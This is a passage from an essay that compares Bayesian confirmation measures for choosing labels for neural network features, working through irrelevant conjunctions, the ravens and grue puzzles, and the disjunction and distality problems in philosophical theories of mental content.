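Apart from constant factors, N is the arithmetic mean of *r* and Z, phi is their geometric mean, and D is their harmonic mean. The larger number dominates an arithmetic mean, and the smaller number dominates a harmonic mean. Z never exceeds 1, while *r* is often in the dozens for a rare content, so N mostly follows R and D mostly follows Z. For poodles, *r* is 89 and Z is 0.0891. N is 0.891, which is almost exactly P(e) × r, and D is 0.089, which is almost exactly Z.

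D doesn't always follow Z, however. For animals, *r* is only 3.75 and Z is 0.94. Because these values are closer together, both affect D, which is 0.75, well below Z. That is why D ranks "mammal" above "animal" while Z ranks "animal" above "mammal".

When a signal raises the probabilities of two candidates that have the same likelihood, R is the same for both, but D, L and Z are higher for the one with the higher prior. Suppose the dataset has 200 beagles and the feature is active on 30 of them. That is 15%, the same rate as for mammals in general, so R is 15 for both. But the feature raises the probability of a beagle from 0.2% to 3%, and the probability of a mammal from 6% to 90%. D is therefore 0.028 for beagle and 0.84 for mammal, and L and Z are also much higher for mammal. Roche discusses this pattern under the name "Matthew effect", after the line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving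 more to those who already have. If two candidates instead have the same posterior, D, R, L and Z are all higher for the one with the lower prior, provided the posterior is below 1.

### When every combination is a candidate

So far the candidates have been ordinary words, but a feature might also stand for a combination such as "poodle or cat". (Philosophers of mind know the threat from such candidates as the disjunction problem.) Suppose we divide the inputs into basic states that don't overlap and together cover everything, and allow every combination of them as a candidate. The example has five basic states:

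| Basic state | Inputs | Active inputs | P(e\|state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| poodle | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| other dog | 1,900 | 710 | 0.374 |
| other mammal | 4,000 | 100 | 0.025 |
| other animal | 14,000 | 50 | 0.0036 |
| no animal | 80,000 | 50 | 0.0006 |

Excluding the empty combination and the one that includes every state, there are 30 candidates, but only four need checking. When the states are sorted by P(e|state), as in the table, the combination with the highest score on D, R, L, N, phi or Z always consists of the states from the top of the list down to some cut-off, and the choice of measure affects only where that cut-off falls.

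To see why, we can plot each combination as a point, with P(h) on the horizontal axis and P(h and e) on the vertical axis. Adding a state moves the point right by that state's share of the inputs and up by that share times P(e|state), so the slope of the step is P(e|state). If we start with no states and add them from highest P(e|state) to lowest, the steps get less steep and trace a boundary that bends downwards. Its corners are the top-down combinations. Every other combination lies on or below the boundary, because taking the steepest steps first gains the most height over any given distance.

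Now draw the contour on which a measure has some value *c* above neutral. For a fixed P(h), raising P(h and e) raises every one of the six measures, so points below the contour score less than *c*. The contours of D, R and Z are straight lines. Those of L, N and phi bend downwards, like the boundary. For N, for example, the contour is:

P(h and e) = P(e) × P(h) + c × P(h) × P(not-h)

Because the contours are straight or bend downwards, a straight line between two points on or below a contour never rises above it. So if two neighbouring corners both score *c* or less, the edge between them does too, and so does everything below that edge. No combination can therefore beat the best corner. (The two ends of the boundary stand for "nothing" and "everything", which aren't candidates, but no score improves as one moves along an edge towards either end.)

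Three of the cut-offs are easy to find:

- R depends on the average rate of activity within *h*. Adding a state with a lower rate brings the average down, so R keeps only the top state.
- D is a sum with one term for each state in *h*, namely the state's share of the inputs times [P(e|state) − P(e)] / P(e). The term is positive when the feature is more active on that state than it is overall, so D keeps every state whose probability the feature raises.
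- Z depends on the average rate outside *h*, and is higher when that rate is lower. It therefore keeps everything except the bottom state.

For each of the other measures, the table gives the rate that a tiny addition to *h* would need to leave the score unchanged. In the table, *a* is P(e|h) and *b* is P(e|not-h). When *h* scores highest on a measure, every state in *h* has a rate at or above the one in the table, and every state outside *h* has a rate at or below it.

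| Measure | Cut-off level | Value for its winner | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | a | 0.900 | poodle |
| N | P(not-h) × a + P(h) × b | 0.899 | poodle |
| phi | (a + b) / 2 | 0.201 | dog |
| L | a × b / P(e) | 0.082 | dog |
| D | P(e) | 0.010 | mammal |
| Z | b | 0.0006 | animal |

The four labels that won in the original comparison are the four top-down combinations, so they also beat the other 26 candidates. The levels can be used to check a winner, but not always to find one. For phi, "poodle" also passes the check (its level is 0.455, between 0.9 and 0.374), but "dog" scores higher.

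L's place in this order can change. Suppose the feature were active on 16 of the 80,000 pictures without an animal, instead of 50. L would then be about 238 for animal and 236 for dog, so it would favour "animal" instead of "dog". That is broader than "mammal", which D would still favour. The dataset may well have more than 34 mislabelled pictures among its 100,000, so L can be unreliable when P(e|not-h) is close to 0.

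What R and Z select depends heavily on how finely we divide the inputs. If we split the poodles by haircut, R selects whichever haircut activates the feature most often. If we split the scenes without animals, Z leaves out only the kind of scene with the least activity, and its label might become "anything except an empty sky". Splitting a state changes what D selects only if the feature's probability of activating for some of the pieces is on the other side of P(e).

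### A feature that is active on exactly the pets

Suppose a feature is active on every picture of a pet and on nothing else. All the dogs in the dataset are pets, but most of the animals aren't. The base rates are 0.005 for dogs, 0.01 for pets and 0.2 for animals.

| Candidate *h* | P(e\|h) | P(e\|not-h) | D | R | L | Z | N | phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 100 | 199 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.71 |
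| pet | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 100 | infinite | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.05 | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | infinite | 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

"Pet" is plainly the best label, and D, N and phi all rank it first, N only narrowly. R ties "pet" with "dog", while L and Z tie it with "animal".

R gives dogs and pets the same score because it doesn't use P(e|not-h). The feature is active on all the dogs, and R doesn't account for the 500 other pets that also activate it. Z doesn't use P(e|h), so the feature being inactive on 95% of animals doesn't affect it. L uses both rates, but dividing any positive rate by zero gives infinity, so L is infinite whether P(e|h) is 1 or 0.05.

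Both ties are consistent with the Weak Law of Likelihood, which applies only when one candidate is strictly better in both ways. One could strengthen the law so that being better in one way and equal in the other is enough. Festa and Cevolani consider two such principles separately. Under the first, if P(e|h) is equal, the candidate with the lower P(e|not-h) wins, which rules out R. Under the second, if P(e|not-h) is equal, the candidate with the higher P(e|h) wins, which rules out a measure that ranks candidates as Z does whenever their probabilities rise. Festa and Cevolani see no obvious reason to choose one principle over the other, but in this case both give the right answer.

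If the feature is active on a single extra picture, L's tie can break in either direction. If that picture has no animal in it, L is 99,000 for "pet" and 4,000 for "animal". If it shows a wild animal, L is still 99,000 for "pet" but remains infinite for "animal". A single missed picture can also break R's tie. If the feature misses one dog, "pet" moves ahead, and if it misses one cat, "dog" does.

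Every feature is ideal in this sense for some candidate, if the candidates are fine-grained enough. Suppose we treat each of the 100,000 inputs in the main example as its own basic state. The feature is then either always or never active on each state, and D, N and phi are all highest for the combination of exactly the 1,000 inputs that activate it. That combination includes the 50 scenes with no animal in them, so none of the feature's activity would count as a mistake. On D or phi, the feature gets a label such as "mammal" or "dog" only because the candidates are limited to broader categories.

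## Arguments in confirmation theory that depend on the measure

Philosophers of science encountered these disagreements long before researchers began labeling neural network features. Confirmation theorists study how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, such as how strongly the return of Halley's comet in 1758 supported Newton's theory of gravitation. Bayesian confirmation theorists say that evidence *e* supports a hypothesis *h* when it raises the probability of *h*, and they measure the amount of support with D, R, L and similar measures.

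Results from confirmation theory apply to signals because the measures use only probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a basic postulate that the support *e* gives *h* depends only on P(h and e), P(h) and P(e). The calculation is therefore the same whether *e* is a comet or an active feature, and whether the probabilities are degrees of belief or shares of a dataset. If two measures rank a pair of hypotheses differently, they also rank two candidate contents differently when the contents have the same three probabilities as the hypotheses.

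### Seven arguments with a missing premise

Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*, examined seven well-known arguments that compare amounts of support. He checked each of them against D, R, L and the surplus, which Carnap had proposed as a measure in its own right. All seven work with D, but each of the other measures breaks at least two. Six of them rely on these steps:

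| Step in the argument | Used to discuss | D | R | L | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an irrelevant claim to *h* lowers its support | irrelevant conjunctions | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Adding it multiplies the support by P(x\|h) | irrelevant conjunctions | yes | no | no | yes |
| If two hypotheses both guarantee *e*, the one with the higher prior gets more support | "grue" | yes | no | yes | yes |
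| For a fixed *h*, a higher posterior means more support | ravens | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The same step again | varied evidence | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Support for *h* is the sum of the support for two parts of *h* | whether induction is possible | yes | no | no | yes |

The seventh is a separate treatment of "grue" by the philosopher Ellery Eells.

"All ravens are black" (*h*) is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A white shoe fits the second statement, so it seems to support the first. The usual Bayesian answer to this ravens puzzle is that the shoe does support *h*, but far less than a black raven does. This answer assumes that if *h* is more probable given the raven than given the shoe, then the raven supports *h* more.

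That reasoning doesn't work with the surplus, which equals D times P(e) and so, for a given D, is larger when the evidence is more common. Suppose a black raven raises the probability of *h* from 0.50 to 0.51 but makes up only one observation in 10,000. Its surplus is 0.000001. If things that are neither black nor ravens raise the probability only to 0.5001 but make up 90% of observations, their surplus is 0.00009, which is 90 times as large. For the same reason, feature C has the largest surplus of the three dog features compared earlier, at 1,740 inputs, against 780 for A and 93 for B.

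"Grue" is Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". In Elliott Sober's solution, the green hypothesis gains more support because it was more probable to begin with. Suppose the evidence has a probability of 0.5 and raises the probability of the green hypothesis from 0.3 to 0.6 and that of the grue hypothesis from 0.001 to 0.002. D is then 0.3 for green and 0.001 for grue, and L is 3.5 for green and 2.002 for grue, but R is 2 for both, so Sober's argument fails with R.

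The last row of the table is Donald Gillies's version of Karl Popper and David Miller's argument that evidence never gives inductive support. Any *h* is equivalent to "*h* or *e*" and "*h* or not-*e*" taken together. The evidence *e* guarantees the first part and can never raise the probability of the second. If the support for *h* is the sum of the support for the two parts, all the positive support goes to the part that follows deductively from *e*. For the feature with 800 dogs among its 1,000 active inputs, D is 0.978 for "dog or active" and −0.198 for "dog or inactive", which add up to 0.78, the value of D for "dog". The PMIs of the two parts are 5.51 and −0.32 bits, which add up to 5.19, but the PMI for "dog" is 5.32. L isn't additive here either, because it is infinite for the first part.

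Fitelson calls these arguments enthymematic because each relies on an unstated premise, that certain measures are the right ones to use. Stating the premise would complete the argument, but the premise would then need a defense. Fitelson saw compelling reasons to prefer D to R but found none in the literature for preferring D to L.

### Adding an irrelevant condition

If Newton's theory predicts a comet's return, then so does Newton's theory combined with Coulomb's law of electric forces, or with anything else. The return therefore seems to support the combination too. The philosopher Clark Glymour gave an absurd example, which combines quantum mechanics with the claim that a church's president is infallible.

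The Bayesian version of the problem applies directly to labels. Suppose the 100,000 inputs are words in a text, 2,000 of them refer to dogs, and a feature is active on 1,000 words, 800 of which refer to dogs. Let *x* be "the word is at an even-numbered position in the text". This is true of half of all words, half of the dog words, half of the active words and half of the active dog words.

| Candidate | Base rate | Posterior | D | R | PMI (bits) | L | Z | N | phi |
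|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 40 | 5.32 | 196 | 0.80 | 0.398 | 0.56 |
| dog, at an even position | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 40 | 5.32 | 66 | 0.39 | 0.394 | 0.39 |

R and PMI can't tell the two labels apart. Fitelson (2002), in *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction*, proves this for any *x* that is independent of *h*, of *e*, and of "*h* and *e*". Under those conditions, adding *x* multiplies both P(h and e) and P(h) by P(x), which then cancels out of R:

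R(h and x) = P(h and e) × P(x) / [P(h) × P(x) × P(e)] = R(h)

In D nothing cancels, because P(x) multiplies both terms of the difference:

D(h and x) = P(x) × P(h|e) − P(x) × P(h) = P(x) × D(h)

The numerator of L stays at 0.40, since the feature activates as often on dog words at even positions as on dog words in general. But the inputs outside the label now include 1,000 dog words at odd positions, 400 of which activate the feature. That raises P(e|not-h) from 0.20% to 0.61%, so L drops to about a third of its previous value.

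Further conditions make this worse for R. With ten more, each independent of everything else and true half the time, the label covers about two of the 100,000 words. Its R is still 40, but its D falls below 0.001.

Exact independence is unusual in real data, but small departures from it don't rescue R. The feature's rate of activity on dog words is the average of its rates on those at even and odd positions, so if these differ at all, one of the halves has a higher R than "dog". With 1,000 dog words at each kind of position, we can work out how many of the 800 active ones would have to be at even positions for "dog, at an even position" to come out ahead:

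| Measure | Active dog words needed at even positions |
|---|---|
| R | 401 |
| N | 404 |
| phi | 565 |
| L | 665 |
| D | 791 |
| Z | 798 |

If position is unrelated to the feature, chance will typically move this number about ten away from 400. That difference is enough to determine the result under R and often under N, but it is far too small to do so under the other measures.

Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, weaken the conditions. They require only that *x* makes no difference to the signal once *h* is true, that is, P(e|h and x) = P(e|h), so *x* can be correlated with *h*. Suppose 30% of dog words occur in passages about parks, a much higher share than for other words, but the feature is just as active on the other dog words. Activity then raises the probability of a passage about parks, but only because it raises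 the probability of a dog. R is again 40 for both "dog" and "dog, in a passage about parks", while D falls from 0.78 to 0.30 × 0.78 = 0.234.

AI researchers have met the same problem when choosing explanations automatically. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014) describes a circuit with four gates, each of which lets current through if it is defective. Current is flowing, and the probable explanations are that A is defective, that B and C are, or that B and D are. A program that chooses the explanation with the highest likelihood, and so the highest R, concludes that all four gates are defective. If the gates fail independently, the prior probability that all four are defective is about 1 in 42,000.

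### Is a lower score enough?

No measure removes the problem. In the example, activity raises the probability of "dog, at an even position" from 1% to 40%, so the feature carries information about that conjunction on every relevance measure. D and L only give it a lower score than "dog".

Maher (2004), in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction*, objects that this only reduces the conflict with intuition, and argues that the intuition is wrong. Maher seems right about whether a signal carries information. Someone who learns that the feature is active should become more confident that there is a dog word at an even position, even though they learn nothing about the position, since half of the words that activate the feature are at even positions, as are half of all words.

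Peter Milne, who has defended the logarithm of R as the one true measure, called the traditional problem a "wretched shibboleth". Fitelson has some sympathy with this view when *h* guarantees *e*, but thinks R's failure in the general case is more serious. A defender of R could reply that an irrelevant condition should make no difference to support, as is the case under R. That may be fine for evidence, but it doesn't help anyone choose a label, because someone who reads "dog, at an even position" would expect the feature to distinguish even positions from odd ones, and it doesn't.

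When a signal counts against a hypothesis, adding an irrelevant condition to the hypothesis can make the signal count against it less on some measures. Suppose 10,000 of the words are about the weather and the feature is active on only 6 of them, 3 of which are at even positions. For "weather", D is −0.094 and R is 0.06. Adding "at an even position" halves D to −0.047 and brings L slightly closer to its neutral value of 1, but leaves R unchanged.

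Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, find this at least as troubling as the original problem. They imagine a Dr. Cheap, who responds to evidence against a hypothesis by adding unrelated claims to it until the damage is negligible. They prove that none of the eight measures in their earlier list both lowers positive support and preserves negative support when someone adds an irrelevant claim. Z does both. (In the example, it stays at −0.94.)

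One could instead accept that adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis weakens the evidence both for and against it. Crupi and Tentori reply that evidence ruling out *h* also rules out "*h* and *x*", and it is hard to see why it should count less against the conjunction. This dispute hardly matters for choosing labels, because nobody would name a feature after something that its activity makes less probable.

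### No measure makes every argument work

All seven arguments in Fitelson's survey worked with D, but Brössel showed in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* (2013) that the case for D as the right measure depended on which arguments one included. He added S, Z, N and two other measures. The first is (L − 1) / (L + 1), John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim's 1952 version of L. The second is P(e|h) − P(e), which ranks the candidates for a fixed signal in the same order as R. He kept the arguments about irrelevant conjunctions and ravens and added two more.

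One requirement on measures of support comes from treating confirmation theory as an extension of deductive logic. If proof is the limiting case of support, support should be at its maximum whenever the evidence *e* guarantees the hypothesis *h*, and at its minimum whenever *e* rules *h* out. Brössel, following Fitelson, calls this requirement Logicality.

Huber (2005), in *What Is the Point of Confirmation?*, asks why anyone should stick to well-confirmed theories. He answers that, on some measures, doing so leads to the most informative of the true theories. A theory is more informative the more possibilities it excludes, so Huber measures informativeness by 1 − P(h). His argument depends on a requirement called Continuity, under which the more informative of two hypotheses gets more support if its posterior probability is at least nearly as high as the other's.

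Brössel turns the four arguments into six requirements, of which the first row below combines two:

| Requirement | D | R | L | Z | S | N | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant claims reduce positive support | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Irrelevant claims reduce negative support | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| For a fixed *h*, support follows the posterior | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
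| Logicality | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Continuity | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

D fails only Logicality, and L fails only Continuity. (The second row leaves out cases where *e* rules out *h*, which avoids Crupi and Tentori's objection but not their intuition about Dr. Cheap.)

No measure can satisfy both Logicality and Continuity. In the previous section's example, a feature is active on exactly the pets, so its activity guarantees both a pet and an animal. Logicality therefore requires the maximum score for both labels. Both posteriors are 1, but "pet" is more informative because pets are rarer than animals, so Continuity requires a higher score for "pet". L and Z give both labels the same score, as Logicality requires, while D scores "pet" higher, as Continuity requires.

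### One notion of support or several?

Someone who believes in a single correct measure has to give up at least one of the four arguments. If they choose D, confirmation theory no longer extends deductive logic in the intended sense. If they choose L, they lose Huber's reason for sticking to well-confirmed theories. Brössel also considers the less drastic option that "support" has more than one meaning, in which case all four arguments could be valid, each for its own notion of support.

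Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, reports David Christensen's view that having a variety of measures is good, because some capture intuitive comparisons that others miss. James Joyce likewise thinks that the measures describe different but legitimate evidential relationships. Carnap noted that scientists have often argued fruitlessly over rival definitions of a term when they were using it for different things. His distinction between overall and incremental support ended one such confusion, and D and L might need to be separated in the same way.

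Brössel finds pluralism very attractive but doesn't think the conflict between the requirements establishes it. Pluralists still have to show that an adequate theory needs at least two of these notions. They also need criteria for excluding measures that capture no important relationship, since otherwise one could rescue almost any argument by making up a measure for it.

Brössel and Huber (2015), in *Bayesian Confirmation*, argue that Bayesian confirmation doesn't serve its main intended purpose of indicating how worthy of belief various hypotheses are. They add that Bayesian confirmation theorists themselves rule out using it to decide which experiments are worth doing. Bradley's *What Is Bayesian Confirmation for?*, however, defends both uses. Even if Brössel and Huber are right, a confirmation measure might still be useful for choosing a label for a signal or neural feature.

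### What carries over to content

The algebraic results apply to neural networks as well as to evidence. In both settings, R gives "dog" and "dog, at an even position" the same score, and no measure can satisfy both Logicality and Continuity. The intuitions that philosophers use to judge these results may not carry over, so each needs to be checked again.

The intuition about irrelevant conditions also applies to labels, arguably more strongly than to evidence. Logicality, the idea that nothing could support a hypothesis better than proof, is natural for evidence but applies less well to labels. The pet feature's activity proves that there is an animal, but "animal" is a poor label for the feature because it misses most animals. Logicality would make more sense if we wanted to know what someone can safely infer from the feature's activity, rather than what the feature is for or what to call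 it.

Sober's treatment of "grue" carries over least well to frequencies counted in a dataset. The label "dog if the text was written before 2100, and cat otherwise" is true of exactly the same inputs as "dog" in any dataset that exists today. The two labels therefore have the same base rate, posterior and likelihood, and every measure in the tables gives them the same score. Sober could separate green from grue because a degree of belief can be higher for one hypothesis than for another that fits all the same observations. Dataset frequencies don't allow this, so ruling out the grue-like label takes either new data or a restriction on which labels are candidates.

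## Theories that give a state its best-supported content

A confirmation theorist can accept several kinds of support and use whichever suits the question. A theory on which a mental state represents whatever it supports most allows less freedom, because changing the measure of support can change what the state represents. Several philosophers and scientists have proposed such theories to explain why a brain state is about dogs, for example, using only causes and probabilities and without assuming that anything already has a meaning. As before, *h* is a candidate content, but *e* is now the event that the state occurs. Only things that can cause the state are candidates, so the state can't represent next week's weather.

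### One measure under several names

The psychologist Marius Usher proposed that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it. Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, uses mutual information to decide which class that is. "Most likely to have caused it" sounds like the highest posterior, but the formal theory works differently. As Artiga and Sebastián state it, *e* represents *h* if and only if it passes two comparisons:

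- Comparison of contents: P(e|h) > P(e|h′) for every other candidate content h′.
- Comparison of states: P(h|e) > P(h|e′) for every other state e′.

Both come from PMI, which ranks the contents of one state by their likelihoods and the states for one content by their posteriors.

Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder’s SINBAD Neurosemantics*, stresses that the direction of conditioning matters because a vulnerable animal has many false alarms. Suppose hawks are around on 1% of occasions, and the animal's danger state then occurs 90% of the time. On another 20% of occasions something harmless moves in the grass, and the state then occurs 20% of the time. It never occurs otherwise. Hawks account for only 18% of the state's occurrences, so if the state represented whatever had the highest posterior, it would represent harmless movements. D gives the same result (0.62 for movements against 0.17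 for hawks). R is 18.4 for hawks and 4.1 for movements, so on Usher's theory the state represents hawks and is usually mistaken. Usher's answer to the problem of false alarms therefore depends on the choice of measure.

The comparison of states is less sensitive to the choice of measure, since D, R, L and Z all rank the states for a fixed content by their posteriors. But it can leave a state with no content. Artiga and Sebastián imagine one group of neurons that responds to mammals in general and another that responds to dogs. Even if dogs trigger the mammal group more reliably than other mammals do, that group doesn't represent dogs, because a dog is more probable given activity in the dog group. "Dog" was the only content that passed the comparison of contents for the mammal group, so strictly speaking that group represents nothing. The brain may also track an object's path with both a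 visual and an auditory network, but Usher's theory allows at most one of them to represent the path, and neither if their posteriors tie.

Robert Rupert's 1999 theory keeps only the comparison of contents, and restricts the candidates to natural kinds, such as biological species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists it as the Best Test Theory. On this theory, a mental term represents the kind whose members are most effective at causing it, so the measure is the likelihood, which ranks candidates as R does. The restriction to natural kinds can change the result. For the feature that was active on 1,000 of 100,000 pictures, the likelihood was 0.90 for poodles and 0.40 for dogs, but if dogs are a natural kind and poodles aren't, the theory gives "dog". However, Artiga and Sebastián report that Rupert counts any kind that is useful to a successful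 science, as long as the science isn't about mental states. Poodles may well be useful to genetics, and would then count as a natural kind too.

Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and neuroscientist, calls a similar proposal the *statistical dependence hypothesis*. On this hypothesis, a neural response refers to the set of causally related events on which it has the highest statistical dependence, taking all stimulus conditions into account. "Dependence" isn't a specific measure, but Roche and Sober read it as PMI.

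Eliasmith (2005), in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*, criticises neuroscientists for relying almost entirely on P(e|h), which they estimate by showing an animal known stimuli and recording the responses. The animal has only the response and must work out what is probably there, which requires P(h|e). Eliasmith wants a theory of content to respect both perspectives. R can be written in terms of either probability, but it still ranks the contents of a single state by P(e|h) alone. So if dependence means PMI, the animal's perspective does not affect which content ranks first. That perspective can still matter elsewhere in the theory, because in *Neurosemantics and Categories* (Eliasmith 2005) content also depends on how later stages of processing decode the response.

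On the more recent *greatest surprise reduction* theory, a signal represents the event whose surprise it reduces most. The surprise of an event is −log₂ P(h), so rare events are more surprising, and the reduction is:

−log₂ P(h) − [−log₂ P(h|e)] = log₂ [P(h|e) / P(h)]

This is PMI again. For the same feature, the surprise of a poodle falls from 9.97 bits to 3.47, a reduction of 6.49, while the surprise of a dog falls by only 5.32. (For P(h), the theory uses the average probability of the event across the signals in the system, which may differ from the base rate.)

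So the four theories, though framed in terms of information, efficiency, dependence and surprise, all rank candidate contents the same way, and apart from Rupert's restriction they all favour "poodle" over "dog" for that feature. *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (Aizawa, 1994) describes a different approach, Dan Lloyd's theory that a state represents the event with the highest probability given that state. On Lloyd's theory, the same feature would represent animals.

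### Bees and droneflies

Artiga and Sebastián object that these theories rule out some common mistakes. The dronefly is a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee, and predators that avoid bees avoid it too. Suppose the predator's avoidance depends on a brain state that occurs in 60% of encounters with each insect, and that 40% of the insects are bees and 60% droneflies. Most of the state's occurrences then come from droneflies. Artiga and Sebastián argue that the state nevertheless represents bees, or something like dangerous animals, since otherwise we couldn't explain why the predator passes up harmless food. But it can't represent bees on Usher's theory, because a bee is no more likely than a dronefly to trigger it.

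Evolution could make the case worse. Mimics weaken the protection that bees get from their appearance, because a predator that is usually wrong about the danger may benefit from attacking anyway. Bees might then evolve to look less like typical bees, in which case droneflies would trigger the state more reliably than bees do.

The example also needs occasions when neither insect is there. If bees and droneflies are the only possibilities, the state occurs 60% of the time whichever is there. The probability of a bee is then 40% with or without the state, so the state carries no information about either insect. So suppose bees are there on 4% of occasions and droneflies on 6%, and the state occurs on 1% of the rest.

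| Candidate *h* | Base rate | P(e\|h) | Posterior | D | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bee | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 8.7 | 12.8 |
| dronefly | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 8.7 | 17.1 |
| bee or dronefly | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 8.7 | 60 |

The objection still applies after the repair, and it doesn't depend on choosing R, because none of the measures gives "bee" alone the highest score. D and L score "bee or dronefly" highest, and R scores all three contents equally.

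Artiga and Sebastián also object that, on these theories, killing some bees could change what a state represents. This is true of D and L, which give a higher score to whichever of the two insects is more common, so bees would have scored higher than droneflies had there been more bees. It isn't true of R, which compares only how reliably each insect triggers the state.

A defender could accept that the predator represents droneflies. Rupert seems willing to accept a similar result for a female animal whose state for choosing a mate correlates better with males of another species. But Artiga and Sebastián point out that this makes the behaviour hard to explain. Another reply is that the predator represents only things that *look like* bees. This is plausible for a simple animal, but people can think about bees as such, and someone who lives among droneflies may misapply the concept most of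 the time without its meaning changing. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that statistics alone can't distinguish such a habitual mistake from a concept that covers both insects, and they suggest adding the notion of a state's function.

### Why "dog" and not "dog or distant fox"?

Under D and L, the predator's state had a combined content, which is an instance of the *disjunction problem*. Suppose an animal has a state that occurs when there is a dog and sometimes when there is a fox in the distance. We want to say that the animal mistakes the fox for a dog, but if the state's content is "dog or distant fox", the content is true in both cases and the animal has made no mistake. Error is impossible under any theory that includes every cause of a state in that state's content.

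Fodor made the problem famous by noting that a state correlates better with the disjunction than with either part. This is true in his loose sense of "correlates", because the posterior is always higher for "dog or distant fox" than for "dog" when foxes also cause the state. A theory like Lloyd's therefore gets the wrong answer whatever the probabilities are, whereas with D, R or L the answer depends on both the measure and the probabilities.

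Let X be "there is a dog" and Y be "there is a distant fox". Suppose they are never both true, each has a base rate of 0.1, and the state occurs in 80% of X cases and 40% of Y cases. The state also sometimes occurs when neither is true.

| How often *e* occurs in other cases | Candidate *h* | Posterior | D | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | X | 0.50 | 0.40 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 5% | Y | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
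| 5% | X or Y | 0.75 | 0.55 | 3.75 | 12.0 |
| 20% | X | 0.29 | 0.19 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 20% | Y | 0.14 | 0.04 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 20% | X or Y | 0.43 | 0.23 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

At 5%, D and L give the content "dog or distant fox", while R gives "dog". At 20%, L switches to "dog", while D and R give the same contents as at 5%. The measure therefore also determines how often the animal is wrong. At 5%, the state is wrong half the time it occurs if it means "dog", but only a quarter of the time if it means "dog or distant fox".

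L switches when the rate in other cases passes 10%. This is an odd consequence for a theory of content, because the animal responds to dogs and foxes exactly as before, yet its response to foxes turns from correct into mistaken because the state now occurs more often when neither is present. D switches too, but not until 35%, because it includes foxes as long as the state raises their probability, and above 35% the state no longer does. Both thresholds are instances of the cut-offs worked out earlier.

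As the derivation of those cut-offs showed, D adds up the scores of a disjunction's parts, while R averages them. Under D, a state that occurs slightly more often with shadows than in general would therefore have to represent dogs or distant foxes or shadows. Under R, a disjunction never scores higher than its highest-scoring part, but this rule excludes too much. "Dog" is equivalent to "poodle or other dog", so if poodles trigger a state more reliably than other dogs do, the averaging that excludes distant foxes also excludes every dog that isn't a poodle.

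Some states also ought to have disjunctive contents. Some surfaces reflect different mixtures of wavelengths but produce the same response in the eye's colour-sensitive cells. Artiga and Sebastián say that the resulting brain state intuitively represents either surface. On R, even a slight difference in how reliably the two surfaces trigger the state removes one of them from its content. Rupert anticipated this and allowed a disjunctive content when several kinds have roughly equal success rates and all the others have much lower ones. But bees and droneflies also have equal success rates, so under this amendment the predator's state represents either insect, and its mistake counts as correct.

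### Why the dog and not the retinal image?

Light from a dog forms an image on the retina, which triggers further activity that leads to a brain state representing the dog. The *distality problem* is to explain why the state represents the dog when a nearer cause, such as the retinal image, usually predicts the state better. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of a brain area that neuroscientists take to represent faces. Neurons in the thalamus, an earlier relay in the visual pathway, also respond when a face is present. If the strongest statistical link determined content, the face area would normally represent those thalamic neurons, which nobody believes.

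Roche and Sober extend the earlier result about the furry texture to theories of content. As with the texture, the image *screens off* the dog, so once we know whether the image is there, the dog makes no difference to the probability of the state. This makes P(e|dog) a weighted average:

P(e|dog) = P(image|dog) × P(e|image) + P(no image|dog) × P(e|no image)

The same formula, with "no dog" in place of "dog", gives P(e|no dog). P(e|dog) and P(e|no dog) are both averages of P(e|image) and P(e|no image), so they lie between those two values. The image therefore has a higher P(e|h) than the dog and a lower P(e|not-h). Under these conditions, every measure that obeys the Weak Law of Likelihood gives more support to the image, the nearer cause, than to the dog.

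For example, suppose the state occurs on 90% of occasions with the image and 1% of those without it. A dog is present on 10% of occasions and produces the image on 80% of them. Something else produces the image on 2% of occasions without a dog. P(e|dog) is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.722, and P(e|no dog) is 0.028. The image scores higher than the dog on D (0.81 against 0.64), R (9.3 against 7.4) and L (90 against 26).

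This result is more damaging than the disjunction problem, because switching between familiar measures doesn't help. It also applies to Usher's full theory, because the dog fails the comparison of contents and so can't be what the state represents, however well it does in the comparison of states.

One could try to exclude the nearer causes from the candidates. Eliasmith suggests excluding anything linked to the state by an internal computation, which would rule out the thalamus. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this rule still leaves light and the surface appearance of objects, because they are outside the brain. The rule also excludes too much, because some brain states represent other states of the brain or body. And if computations operate on representations, as many people think, we would need to know what represents what before we could apply the rule. Rupert's restriction to natural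 kinds has a similar problem. If kinds of light or of early neural activity count as natural kinds, they are still candidates, and if they don't, no state can ever represent them.

### Eight theories and 240 hybrids

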